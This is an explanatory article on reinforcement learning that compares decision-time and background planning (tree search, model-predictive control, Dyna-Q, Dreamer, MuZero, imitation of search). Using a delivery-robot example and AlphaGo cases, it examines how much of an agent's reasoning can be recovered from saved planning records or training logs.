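# How decision-time and background planning affect the inspectability of reinforcement-learning agents

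## What are the two kinds of planning, and what would an inspectable record contain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The learned part of the agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can read the reason for a particular action from the network's weights. Some agents predict what would follow from several different actions before they take one. An engineer can save those predictions and use them later to investigate, for example, why a delivery robot turned left. Other agents make their predictions only during training, so there is nothing comparable to save when they act.

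### States, rewards, values and models

Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position, its battery level and the whereabouts of nearby carts, and the actions are its available moves. Engineers choose the rewards. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the agent loses 0.01 at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target and gains 10 for finishing the puzzle. The penalty at each step gives the agent a reason to finish quickly.

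Real agents rarely have access to the state. They receive an observation, such as a camera image, and must infer the state from it. Many agents compress their observations into a latent state, a vector of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The network can easily use these numbers, but a person inspecting the agent would struggle to interpret them.

The agent's goal is the total reward over the whole future, and most methods give later rewards less weight. They do this with a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

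r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 after one step, and about 3.5 after ten steps.

A policy is the agent's rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the total discounted reward to expect from a state, usually written V(s), or from taking an action in a state, written Q(s, a). Values depend on what the agent will do afterwards, so a junction is worth more to a robot that steers well from there on. An agent with an accurate Q can act well by choosing the action with the highest value. It doesn't need to know why that value is highest, and the values don't include the reason.

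The last component is the world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Programmers may supply it, as with the rules of chess, or it may be a network that learns from experience. Some world models give the probability of every possible next state, while others randomly draw one possible next state at a time. An agent can apply the model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in, to produce a rollout, which is an imagined sequence of actions, states and rewards. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for sequences that really happened and "rollout" for imagined ones. This distinction helps separate what an agent predicted from what happened.

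Oh also warns that researchers use "world model" inconsistently. The older meaning is an explicit component that someone can run forward. More recently, the term has also come to cover any internal representation that captures predictive regularities, even if the network has no separate function to query. The older meaning is the relevant one for inspection, because an engineer can log a prediction only if some component outputs it.

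### When the agent uses its model

Planning means using a world model to work out how to act. In decision-time planning, the agent plans when it reaches a state, chooses one action for that state, and starts afresh at the next state. In background planning, the agent uses the model to improve a policy or value function for many states. When it later reaches one of those states, it acts on that policy or value function without consulting the model.

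Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, illustrate the contrast by writing two simple algorithms, an online Monte Carlo planner from 1996 and Dyna-Q from 1990, as one program with a few lines swapped. Both keep a table of Q values, learn a world model from real experience, and update the table after each real step. The Monte Carlo planner calls the model when it picks an action, running rollouts from the current state and choosing based on the results. Dyna-Q picks an action using only a table lookup. It calls the model after acting, when it draws states and actions at random, uses the model to predict what would follow, and adjusts the table accordingly.

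That difference of a few lines matters a good deal for inspection. The Monte Carlo planner makes its predictions after it observes the state and before it acts, and they are about the choice it is making. Dyna-Q's predictions are mostly about states the agent isn't in, and each one is kept only as a small change to a number in a table.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines background planning as planning that doesn't immediately improve the agent's next decision. It can continue after the agent starts work, as in Dyna-Q, which plans between real steps. Typically, though, the agent does all of it in training. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes this as amortising the planning into a reactive policy. The designer runs the computation in advance and gets a function that maps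 the current observation straight to an action. Decision-time planning is much slower because the agent plans again at every step.

The main families sort as follows.

| Family | Use of the model when acting | Use of the model in training | Kind of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive control | Scores candidate action sequences; the agent takes the first action of the best one, then replans | None required | Decision-time |
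| Tree search | Builds a branching set of rollouts from the current state | None required | Decision-time |
| Dyna | No look-ahead | Generates imagined experience to train on alongside real experience | Background |
| Dreamer | No look-ahead | Generates rollouts of latent states, from which the policy learns | Background |
| MuZero | Runs a tree search over latent states | Supplies search results as training targets | Both |

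MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own world model, is hard to classify. Alver and Precup call it a decision-time planner, and Murphy classifies it the same way, which is reasonable if the aim is to sort algorithms by whether they plan online at all. But MuZero also trains its policy network to imitate the results of its own searches, which uses the model to improve a policy for later use.

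Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these roles experimentally in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. One variant of MuZero searches only to produce training targets and takes every action directly from its policy network. Another uses search during training both to produce targets and to choose actions, but doesn't search at test time. Full MuZero searches throughout. The last two train identically and differ only in whether they search at test time. So "decision-time" and "background" describe how an agent is running, which can change without retraining. An inspector who knows only that a system is MuZero doesn't know whether it used search to choose a particular action.

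A reactive policy has no explicit planner whose outputs an engineer can simply write to a file, but its network could in principle have learned to do something like planning internally. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their definition doesn't require a separate world model, and they found a Sokoban agent that meets it without one.

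### What goes into the record

Suppose an engineer writes those outputs to a file. To account for one action, the file must include the options the agent compared, the outcomes the model predicted for each, the scores the planner gave them, and the selection rule that turned the scores into an action. Together, these make up a planning record.

Agents often use a rule other than taking the highest-scoring action, so a record should state the selection rule. People are more likely to leave this out than any other part, because the rule seems too obvious to write down. In Murphy's account of Monte Carlo tree search, the planner may return either the action with the best estimated value or probabilities over all the actions. MuZero, as Hamrick and colleagues describe it, draws its action at random from probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each action. The two simple algorithms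 that Alver and Precup compare are both "ε-greedy", meaning that they occasionally ignore the scores and act at random. A record of such an agent should include the random draw. Otherwise, an inspector may look for a reason behind an action that was chosen by chance.

Having all four parts doesn't make a record good. Three further tests apply to it.

A record is faithful if its contents caused the action. Even a record whose entries are all accurate can be unfaithful. For example, a robot might act on a reactive policy while a planner runs alongside and writes its conclusions to the log. The log would be readable, but it would have no effect on what the robot did. Bush and colleagues tested for a causal link in their Sokoban agent by altering the plans they had found inside the network and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. A planning record can be tested the same way, by changing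 the stored scores before the selection rule runs and checking whether the action changes accordingly.

A record is legible if a person can understand the states and outcomes in it. A list of street positions is legible, but a list of latent states isn't unless something can translate them. Some world models include a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a predicted observation, and Oh mentions interpretation as one of its uses. Standard MuZero has no decoder. Hamrick and colleagues point out that it is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so nothing in training encourages its latent states to resemble anything a person could picture. MuZero's record could therefore be faithful but hard to understand.

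Coverage is how many of the available options, and how much of their consequences, the record includes. It is almost never complete because there are too many possibilities. A robot with three actions at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action sequences, even before allowing for chance events. Planners therefore sample. Random shooting, the crudest version of model-predictive control, tries a batch of random action sequences and keeps the best. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero 150 simulations per move for Go on a 9×9 board, where there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 ways to place just the first two stones. Even a complete log of those simulations would leave out most of what might happen next.

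The record of predicted consequences is also limited, because most planners stop a rollout after some number of steps and use the value function to estimate the return from everything later. The record then contains one number in place of the later events. For example, a planner that looks two steps ahead records predicted events for only those two steps and relies on a value estimate for the rest.

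### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot at a junction with three options illustrates the difference between an outcome and a score.

- Going left is the short route. The robot has a 90% chance of delivering its parcel, for a reward of +10, and a 10% chance of colliding with a cart, for a reward of −20.
- Going right is longer and safe, for a certain +6.
- Waiting earns nothing, and the robot faces the same choice one step later, with a discount of 0.9.

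The expected value of going left is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7.0. Going right is worth 6. If the robot waits, its best option afterwards is still to go left, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 7.0 = 6.3. A robot that chooses the action with the highest expected value goes left.

Suppose only the score, 7.0, was saved. A certain reward of +7 has the same expected value, and so does a coin toss between +34 and −20, which would mean a collision on half of all trips. The score is correct in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a harmless route from a reckless one. Averaging has removed the collision, which is what a safety inspector most wants to see. The score for waiting, 6.3, hides the same risk less obviously. Waiting looks cautious, but it beats the safe route only because the robot plans to go left a moment later, with the same 10% chance of hitting a cart.

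If the record includes the predicted outcomes, an inspector can question the robot's model. Going left is better than going right only if the chance of a collision, p, is below about 13%, since 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p equals 6 at p ≈ 0.133. The robot's estimate of 10% isn't far below that. Someone who knows that the left-hand corridor fills with carts at noon could conclude from the record that the robot should have gone right. If the record contained only the value 7.0, they would have no collision estimate to check against what they know about the corridor.

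## What does an agent that plans at every decision leave behind?

The robot at the junction had exact probabilities, but most planners can't calculate expected values exactly, so they run a limited number of rollouts and average the results. An engineer who saves a planner's output gets a table of counts and averages, and some of those averages may come from a single rollout.

### How a tree search chooses an action

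AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, plans with Monte Carlo tree search. MuZero uses nearly the same search, but it relies on its learned model, whereas AlphaZero has the rules of the game from the start (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

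*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Its program, MuZero, starts each search tree with only the current state. Each branch is an action from some state, and the program stores its number of visits N, mean value Q, policy prior P, predicted reward and predicted next state. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

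The first step is selection. Starting from the current state, the program repeatedly follows the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Here N_total is the number of visits so far to all the actions from that state. The first term favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations. The second is a bonus for actions with a high prior, and it shrinks as visits to that action accumulate. The number c sets the weight of the bonus. In MuZero, c is 1.25 + log((N_total + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

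Selection ends when the search picks an action it hasn't yet tried from the state it has reached. The world model then predicts the reward and the next state, and the program expands the tree by adding that state as a new node. To evaluate the new state, the network estimates its value, v, and gives a prior for each action available there.

The last step is to back up the result. For each branch on the path, the program adds the discounted rewards predicted from there on to the discounted value v. This gives a return, G, which goes into the branch's running average:

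new Q = (N × Q + G) / (N + 1)

The program then adds 1 to N and starts the next simulation.

After the last simulation, the program chooses its action using the visit counts, and it doesn't look at the mean values again. The probability of choosing action a is

N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the actions b and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and as T approaches 0 the most-visited action wins almost every time. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 over the course of Atari training. AlphaZero draws its moves in proportion to visits during training but always plays the most-visited move in matches.

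The agent makes its final choice by visit count rather than mean value because one lucky result can give an action a high mean, whereas an action collects many visits only if its score stays high through many simulations.

### Eight simulations at the junction

Suppose the delivery robot runs eight simulations. Its policy prior is 0.6 for going left, 0.3 for going right and 0.1 for waiting, and c is 1.25. The values need to lie between 0 and 1, so a collision (−20) becomes 0, a delivery by the short route (+10) becomes 1, and a delivery by the safe route (+6) becomes 26/30, or about 0.87.

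The first time the search tries left or right, the value network estimates the value of the position just inside that corridor. It gives 0.90 for the left, which is the expected value of 7.0 after scaling, and 0.87 for the right. On later visits, the rollout continues down the corridor and the world model samples what happens there. The discount applies only to waiting, as before.

An action with no visits has no mean value, so the program has to assign one. AlphaZero treats an untried move as a draw, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the developer documentation of an open-source chess engine. The robot likewise uses 0.5, the middle of its scale. All three actions therefore start tied, and the robot chooses the one with the highest prior.

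| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Score of wait | Action followed | Result | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Left | Network estimate | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.63 | Left | Delivered | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.68 | Left | Delivered | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.72 | Left | Collision | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Right | Network estimate | 0.87 |
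| 6 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 0.78 | Right | Delivered | 0.87 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.81 | Right | Delivered | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.83 | Left | Delivered | 1.00 |

The collision in simulation 4 cuts left's mean from 0.97 to 0.725. In simulation 5, left therefore scores 0.725 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √4 / 5 = 1.025. Right still has its invented value of 0.5, but its bonus is large because it has no visits, so it scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √4 / 1 = 1.25. The search switches to the right-hand corridor and stays there until left's bonus grows enough for it to return to left.

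The planning record for the decision looks like this.

| Action | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 5 | 0.78 | Drive on; parcel delivered |
| Right | 0.3 | 3 | 0.87 | Drive on; parcel delivered |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 | None | None |

If the robot takes the most-visited action, it goes left, though an inspector would see that right has the higher mean. Four of left's five visits came before the search had tried anything else, and the collision lowered left's mean but not its visit count. With a different selection rule, such as taking the highest mean, the robot would have gone right from the same tree. At a temperature of 1, it would go left with probability 5/8, or about 63%, and at 0.25 with probability 625/706, or about 89%.

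Mismatches like this also occur in much longer searches. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives statistics from a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe in which the program ran 24,465 simulations. It played the most-visited move even though another move's estimated chance of winning was higher by a trivial 0.02 percentage points. At the junction, the difference is 2.6 points of reward, because a mean of 0.78 converts back to an expected reward of 3.4, compared with 6 for going right.

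That 3.4 is a poor estimate. The robot's model gives a 10% chance of collision, which makes left worth 7.0, but the search happened to draw one collision in four tries. An inspector who relied on the tree alone would think the model predicted a collision on a quarter of trips. Underestimating the risk is more likely, because four draws contain no collision 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, and the record would then show every rollout ending in a delivery. To find out what the model predicts, the inspector needs the model's probabilities as well as the sampled outcomes.

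MuZero's own model is deterministic and predicts a single latent state for each action, so it wouldn't have shown a collision. The risk of one could only appear as a slightly lower value.

MuZero's scaling also makes records harder to compare. It subtracts the lowest value found so far in the tree and divides by the range between the lowest and highest, rather than using fixed limits. A scaled value of 0.9 may therefore correspond to very different expected rewards in two searches. Engineers should log the unscaled values, or at least the minimum and maximum.

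### Sampled plans in model-predictive control

Model-predictive control leaves a simpler record. It contains the action sequences the planner sampled, with the predicted states and total predicted reward for each. At the junction, a batch of four might look like this.

| Action sequence | Predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left, drive on | Parcel delivered | 10.0 |
| Left, drive on | Collision with a cart | −20.0 |
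| Right, drive on | Parcel delivered | 6.0 |
| Wait, go right | Parcel delivered one step late | 5.4 |

The robot goes left because the first row has the highest score. A reader can see from the table that this is a bad reason, because the second row has the same actions and ends in a collision. The planner ran each sequence once and chose the one that happened to score highest. If it had averaged the two rows for left, it would have got −5 and gone right. Neither the first row's score nor −5 is close to 7.0, the value of going left under the robot's own model. The remedy is to run each sequence many times.

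Each row is a complete rollout, so a person doesn't have to disentangle many futures that have been averaged together. But the record has no visit counts to show which plans the planner examined thoroughly. If the actions are continuous, like a steering angle, there is also no complete list of options to check the sample against. Because the robot replans at every step, the actions after the first are only forecasts of its behaviour, and it may never carry them out.

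An engineer needs more than the saved action sequences to recover the predictions. In the general rollout procedure that Oh describes, the model starts from an encoded observation and a summary of past events, then draws each new latent state at random, so running the same actions through the same model again may produce different states. The log therefore has to include either the predicted states or the starting point and the random seed.

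### What disappears after the action

A tree search has to store statistics while it runs, but the program doesn't use most of them after it acts. According to Hamrick and colleagues, MuZero keeps five items from each step for training: the observation, the action, the reward, the search's final probabilities over actions, and its value for the current state. At the junction, with a temperature of 1, the last two would be (62.5%, 37.5%, 0%) and 0.81, the average of all eight results. Nobody could tell from those numbers that the search had predicted a collision.

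Even this summary is temporary. Schrittwieser and colleagues stored only the most recent million board games, discarding the oldest as new ones were added.

An engineer could reproduce a search only with the network weights used at that moment. During training, MuZero switches to an updated network every 1,000 training steps. A variant of the program repeats old searches with the newest network to produce better training targets. An inspector could use these repeated searches to see what a later agent would have considered in the same position. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the top of the tree during training, so that it tries a wider range of moves. Rerunning the search without the same noise could produce a different tree.

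A log written partway through a search can include losses that the search never found. Programs evaluate several positions at once to keep their hardware busy, and many temporarily count each unfinished simulation as a loss so that the next one takes a different path. Lc0 uses a newer method that avoids these false losses by adding the visit without changing the mean value.

Game engines make much of this information available because players want it for analysis. A thread on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, *buying a new computer*, includes a log of Lc0 running with an optional setting called "verbose-move-stats". The log's first ordinary output line gives the search depth, elapsed time, number of positions (four), a score of 0.63 pawns, and the best sequence of moves found so far, which is a single pawn move. That is enough for someone who only wants to know the best move, but it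 includes no information about the alternatives.

KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, outputs far more. Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the documentation for a software library that reads KataGo's output, lists fields for each move's visits, estimated chance of winning, expected lead in points, prior and rank. It also lists a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that falls further below the mean when the results are few or vary widely. Such a bound would have been useful at the junction, where left's five results vary enough to give their mean a standard error of about 0.2, while right's three are identical. A cautious reader would therefore put right well ahead.

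Researchers have used these fields to study KataGo's mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the engine on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can also answer, and examined its choices using the values, lower bounds, winning chances and visit counts from its search. With the solver's answers, researchers could tell when convincing numbers supported the wrong move, but someone inspecting a delivery robot rarely has such a solver.

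### Why the tree may not answer "why not X?"

People who question a decision usually have an alternative in mind. At the junction, someone might ask why the robot didn't wait. Waiting is worth 6.3, or 0.88 on the scaled range, which is slightly better than going right. But the search never tried waiting, so its only value for that action was the invented 0.5. With these priors, the search would have first tried waiting only after twenty-odd simulations.

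Lc0 calculates its placeholder for an untried move differently. It takes the value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows as the search tries more of the likely moves, on the assumption that the remaining ones are probably worse. This is a sensible way to direct a search, but the result isn't evidence about the move. A log should mark it as a placeholder, or an inspector may mistake it for a prediction.

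Even successful agents often leave some actions untried in their searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move, so at least two of the game's eight possible actions went unexamined at every decision. It still learned to play effectively. Larger searches also leave actions untried further down the tree. On a full-size Go board, with up to 362 moves from each state, a tree of 800 simulations has about 290,000 branches, and the search has followed at most 800 of them.

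A branch with only a few visits has an unreliable value estimate. Neural networks make errors when they evaluate positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that averaging tends to cancel these errors in a large subtree. A small subtree has few evaluations to average. If the errors were independent, averaging a hundred evaluations would reduce a typical error of 0.2 to 0.02. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, because the same network evaluates many similar positions and can make the same error on all of them. With a single visit, the branch's value is one network evaluation, made before the search has considered any replies.

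The way the search allocates visits makes this worse. An action whose first few results are unlucky gets a lower score and so receives fewer visits. Its recorded mean may then stay low only because the search visited other actions instead.

Kowalski and colleagues give examples from a program that can play more than 1,400 games. In a game of Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, it ran 4,671 simulations across 221 legal moves. The move it played, K12, received 1,111 visits. Another move, K14, received five, with a mean result of −0.6 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With no draws, that is one win and four losses. If the five results were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of winning would run from about 1% to 72%. This is very weak evidence that the program rejected K14 because it was a bad move.

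The same program also pools results for each move from elsewhere in the tree, including simulations in which the player made that move later. K14's pooled score came from 1,090 results and corresponds to a 51% chance of winning, compared with an ordinary estimate of 20% from its own five visits. The pooled scores influenced the program's choice of K12. 95 other moves had higher ordinary estimates than K12, including M14 with an estimated 100% chance of winning, so a log without the pooled scores would make K12 look like a serious mistake.

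In a Connect Four position from the same study, the search proved that a move loses, even though the move's mean of 0.2 after five visits suggests a 60% chance of winning. It proved this using upper and lower limits on each move's true result, which this version of the program keeps and updates when it reaches the end of a game. Without those limits, the record would have indicated the wrong winner.

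Errors in the world model are a further weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, then compared the rewards their models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The predictions were less accurate for behaviour further from what the agent had done while collecting its training data. The policy prior steers the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. This helps the agent choose well, but an unusual alternative may have few visits, each based on poor predictions.

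An engineer can start a new search from the waiting action, which may well show whether waiting would have been a good idea. The new search doesn't explain the original decision, because its rollouts didn't exist when the robot acted. The robot didn't wait because the prior of 0.1 kept waiting's score too low for the search to try it. The reason for that low prior lies in the network's weights, which a planning record doesn't include.

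### AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 moves

The most famous prior of this sort comes from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and Google later reported that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

Fan Hui, a professional player whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It most likely came from the policy network, which, according to Google DeepMind, first learned from thousands of expert games. If so, the figure is the prior for move 37, which explains why the move surprised people but is a reason against playing it. If AlphaGo's bonus worked like AlphaZero's, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 would get one three-thousandth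 of the bonus of an untried move with a prior of 0.3. The reason for choosing move 37 must have come from elsewhere in the search, and an inspector would look for it in the move's visits, mean value and best continuation.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same 1 in 10,000 prior as move 37. AlphaGo had been in a strong position, but *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Google's series of match reports, notes that it made a mistake on its next move, and Lee went on to win. The low prior doesn't show that AlphaGo had barely examined Lee's move, because its search had examined move 37 closely enough to play it despite the same prior.

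DeepMind later released commentaries on the games that include AlphaGo's real-time assessments (*American Go E-Journal*, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*). Assessments of who is winning could show when AlphaGo's estimate of its chances in the fourth game fell. To find out whether its search had neglected Lee's reply at move 78, an inspector would need the search tree from AlphaGo's turn at move 77 and the number of visits to Lee's move in that tree.

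## What does a policy trained by background planning leave behind?

All that remains of the planning behind a reactive policy is its effect on a table of values or a network's weights. The policy never builds a search tree like the one AlphaGo built at move 77, which an engineer could have saved.

### Dyna-Q keeps an average

For each imagined transition, Dyna-Q picks a state S and an action A that it has tried there before. The model supplies a reward R and a next state S′, and the program changes one entry in the table:

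Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [R + γ × max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The target is R + γ × max Q(S′, a), which is the imagined reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the trip is over, the target is just R. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

The simplest version of Dyna-Q assumes that an action always has the same result, so its model stores only the latest result. After a safe trip down the left-hand corridor, it would predict no collisions, and after a crash it would always predict a collision. Suppose instead that the robot's model samples a collision 10% of the time, that α is 0.1, and that the table starts with the correct values for the junction. Five imagined transitions might go like this:

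| Imagined transition | Target | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting values) | | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.30 |
| Left, parcel delivered | 10 | 7.30 | 6.00 | 6.30 |
| Left, collision | −20 | 4.57 | 6.00 | 6.30 |
| Right, parcel delivered | 6 | 4.57 | 6.00 | 6.30 |
| Wait, back at the junction | 5.67 | 4.57 | 6.00 | 6.24 |
| Left, parcel delivered | 10 | 5.11 | 6.00 | 6.24 |

If the robot reaches the junction now and takes the action with the highest value, it waits. Waiting was worth 6.3 only because the robot could then go left for 7.0, and left no longer has that high a value in the table. If the robot goes right after waiting, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is less than going right immediately. An inspector who opened the table would find only 5.11 for left, 6.00 for right and 6.24 for waiting, because the program has overwritten the 7.0 that would explain the 6.24.

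The imagined collision disappears in the same way. It lowered the value of going left by 2.73, and each later update of that entry shrinks the remaining effect by a tenth. After fifty more updates, about 0.014 of it remains. The inspector can't count the outcomes that went into the entry, because their order also affects the value. If the collision had come before the two deliveries, the same three outcomes would have left a value of 5.38 instead of 5.11. A smaller step size would make the values steadier, but each entry would still be a single number.

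### Dreamer trains on imagined rollouts

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn by acting inside a neural world model. According to Murphy, it grew out of PlaNet, which used model-predictive control. An engineer could therefore have logged the plans that PlaNet compared. Dreamer moved planning with the model from decision time into training.

Its policy is called the actor and its value function the critic. Training starts a rollout from some latent state. The actor picks an action, the model samples the next latent state, and this repeats for a set number of steps, with a predicted reward at each one. The critic estimates the rewards after the rollout ends. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely to repeat the others.

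These rollouts can be numerous and unreadable. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version of Dreamer, reports running 2,500 of them in parallel on a single graphics processor. This was possible because the program predicted only latent states in these rollouts, without turning them into images.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. A large network first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised on imagined rollouts. In hour-long tests, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds, which takes a human about 20 minutes, in 0.7%.

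In the last phase of training Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues froze the large network and changed only two small networks attached to it, one for the policy and one for the value. Everything the agent learned from its imagined rollouts is therefore in the weights of those two networks. Some of its actions may not come from imagined outcomes, because the policy began as an imitation of human players and training penalised it for moving far from that starting point. The agent might dig in a particular spot simply because people did.

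The training rule also discards information before it reaches the policy's weights. It subtracts the critic's estimate from the return of an imagined action and uses only the sign of the result. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 7.0 from the junction. If an imagined collision returns 27 points less than that and a safe delivery by the right-hand route returns 1 point less, the rule treats both equally as examples of what not to do.

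The critic does learn from the size of a loss. It outputs probabilities over possible returns, so a small chance of a terrible return might show up if an engineer saved all the probabilities instead of just the average return. Even then, the inspector would see a chance of losing 20 points but nothing about a cart.

### Imitating a planner

A policy can also learn by copying the decisions of a program that searches. AlphaZero's policy network does this with its own searches, and so does the network in Lc0, whose full name is Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes Leela's training targets. For each position, the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits at the top of the search tree, and the value estimate learns to match the result of the game. The policy's training loss is

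−Σ (share of visits to a) × log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to move a. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The robot's eight simulations at the junction gave visit shares of 62.5% for left, 37.5% for right and 0% for waiting. Training on these shares would push the policy's probability of waiting from 10% towards zero, even though the search never tried waiting and so produced no evidence against it. In the finished policy, an action that many searches found to be poor looks the same as one they never tried.

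Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a different program as the teacher. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous searching. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

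The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Researchers have since built stronger networks that also choose moves without a tree search. *Chessformer* (2026) presents one with 191 million parameters, distilled from Leela.

An engineer who logged the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues would get part of a planning record. The log would include a score for every legal move, which covers the immediate options better than many tree searches do. It would contain no predicted replies or later positions, because the training data included only Stockfish's final estimates, not the lines of play behind them. The network also outputs probabilities over 128 ranges of winning chances. Their spread mostly reflects uncertainty about Stockfish's estimate, because the network learned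 from one slightly blurred estimate per move, but an inspector could easily mistake it for risk.

The inspector could rerun Stockfish on the same position to see what the teacher would have considered, but this is of limited use because the student often disagrees with the teacher. A small, 9-million-parameter version of the transformer chose Stockfish's preferred move in only about 63% of test positions. Usually there is also no original search to look up. Only 14.7% of the positions in a test set of ordinary games had appeared in the training data, so for the rest the network was generalising from searches of other positions.

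More recent training methods move the network further from the search it learned from. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that visit counts are a poor guide to playing without search. A move that a search visits heavily may be worse than another for a player that can't search afterwards, and a player without search also ends up in different positions. They had a network trained on Leela's visit counts play against itself without search and learn from its own estimates of who was winning. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. After this training, even a complete record of Leela's searches would not fully explain the network's moves.

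Miłosz and colleagues also looked at the puzzles that the original network got wrong, and in 71% of them the correct move had the second-highest probability. A log of the full list of probabilities would have shown this, so such a log is worth keeping. It still wouldn't show why the network gave the winning move a lower probability than the move it chose.

### Can a training log explain an action?

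Imagined rollouts exist during training, and engineers could log them. Hafner and colleagues turned some of Dreamer 4's rollouts into video for their paper, so a person could watch them.

The imagined rollouts were generated during training, not when the agent made the decision we want to explain. Dreamer 4's rollouts start from moments in the recorded human games, and their actions were chosen by an earlier version of the policy, which thousands of small updates have since changed. Suppose the delivery robot learned this way and turned left this morning. Its training log might contain many imagined trips through similar junctions, some ending in collisions, but the robot didn't consult any of them before turning. Each trip had adjusted the weights slightly, months earlier, and the action came from the combined result, so naming one trip as the reason for the turn would be a guess.

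An engineer can still use a log to run an experiment, by repeating the training without some of the logged experience and checking whether the action changes. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* with a simulated car that learned a table of values using the same update rule as Dyna-Q. They stored every update and replayed them in order without some of the "bad experiences", such as leaving the road or cutting into the oncoming lane. They then compared the original car with a version that had learned without these experiences, or without the penalties for them. When that version failed as a result, they looked for decisions at which the original car would have chosen differently.

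The study covered 47 such decisions. In 46 of them, altering a small group of logged events made the trained car choose the failing version's action, and for 25 decisions a single event was enough. In one case, the car preferred to brake and steer left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The replay traced this to training episode 435, where going straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. That update had cut the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53, and without it the car would have gone straight.

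So training logs can sometimes explain single actions. The car learned from a driving simulator rather than its own world model, but Dyna-Q's imagined updates have the same form, so the replay should work on them too. At the junction, the replay could show which imagined collision made the robot wait.

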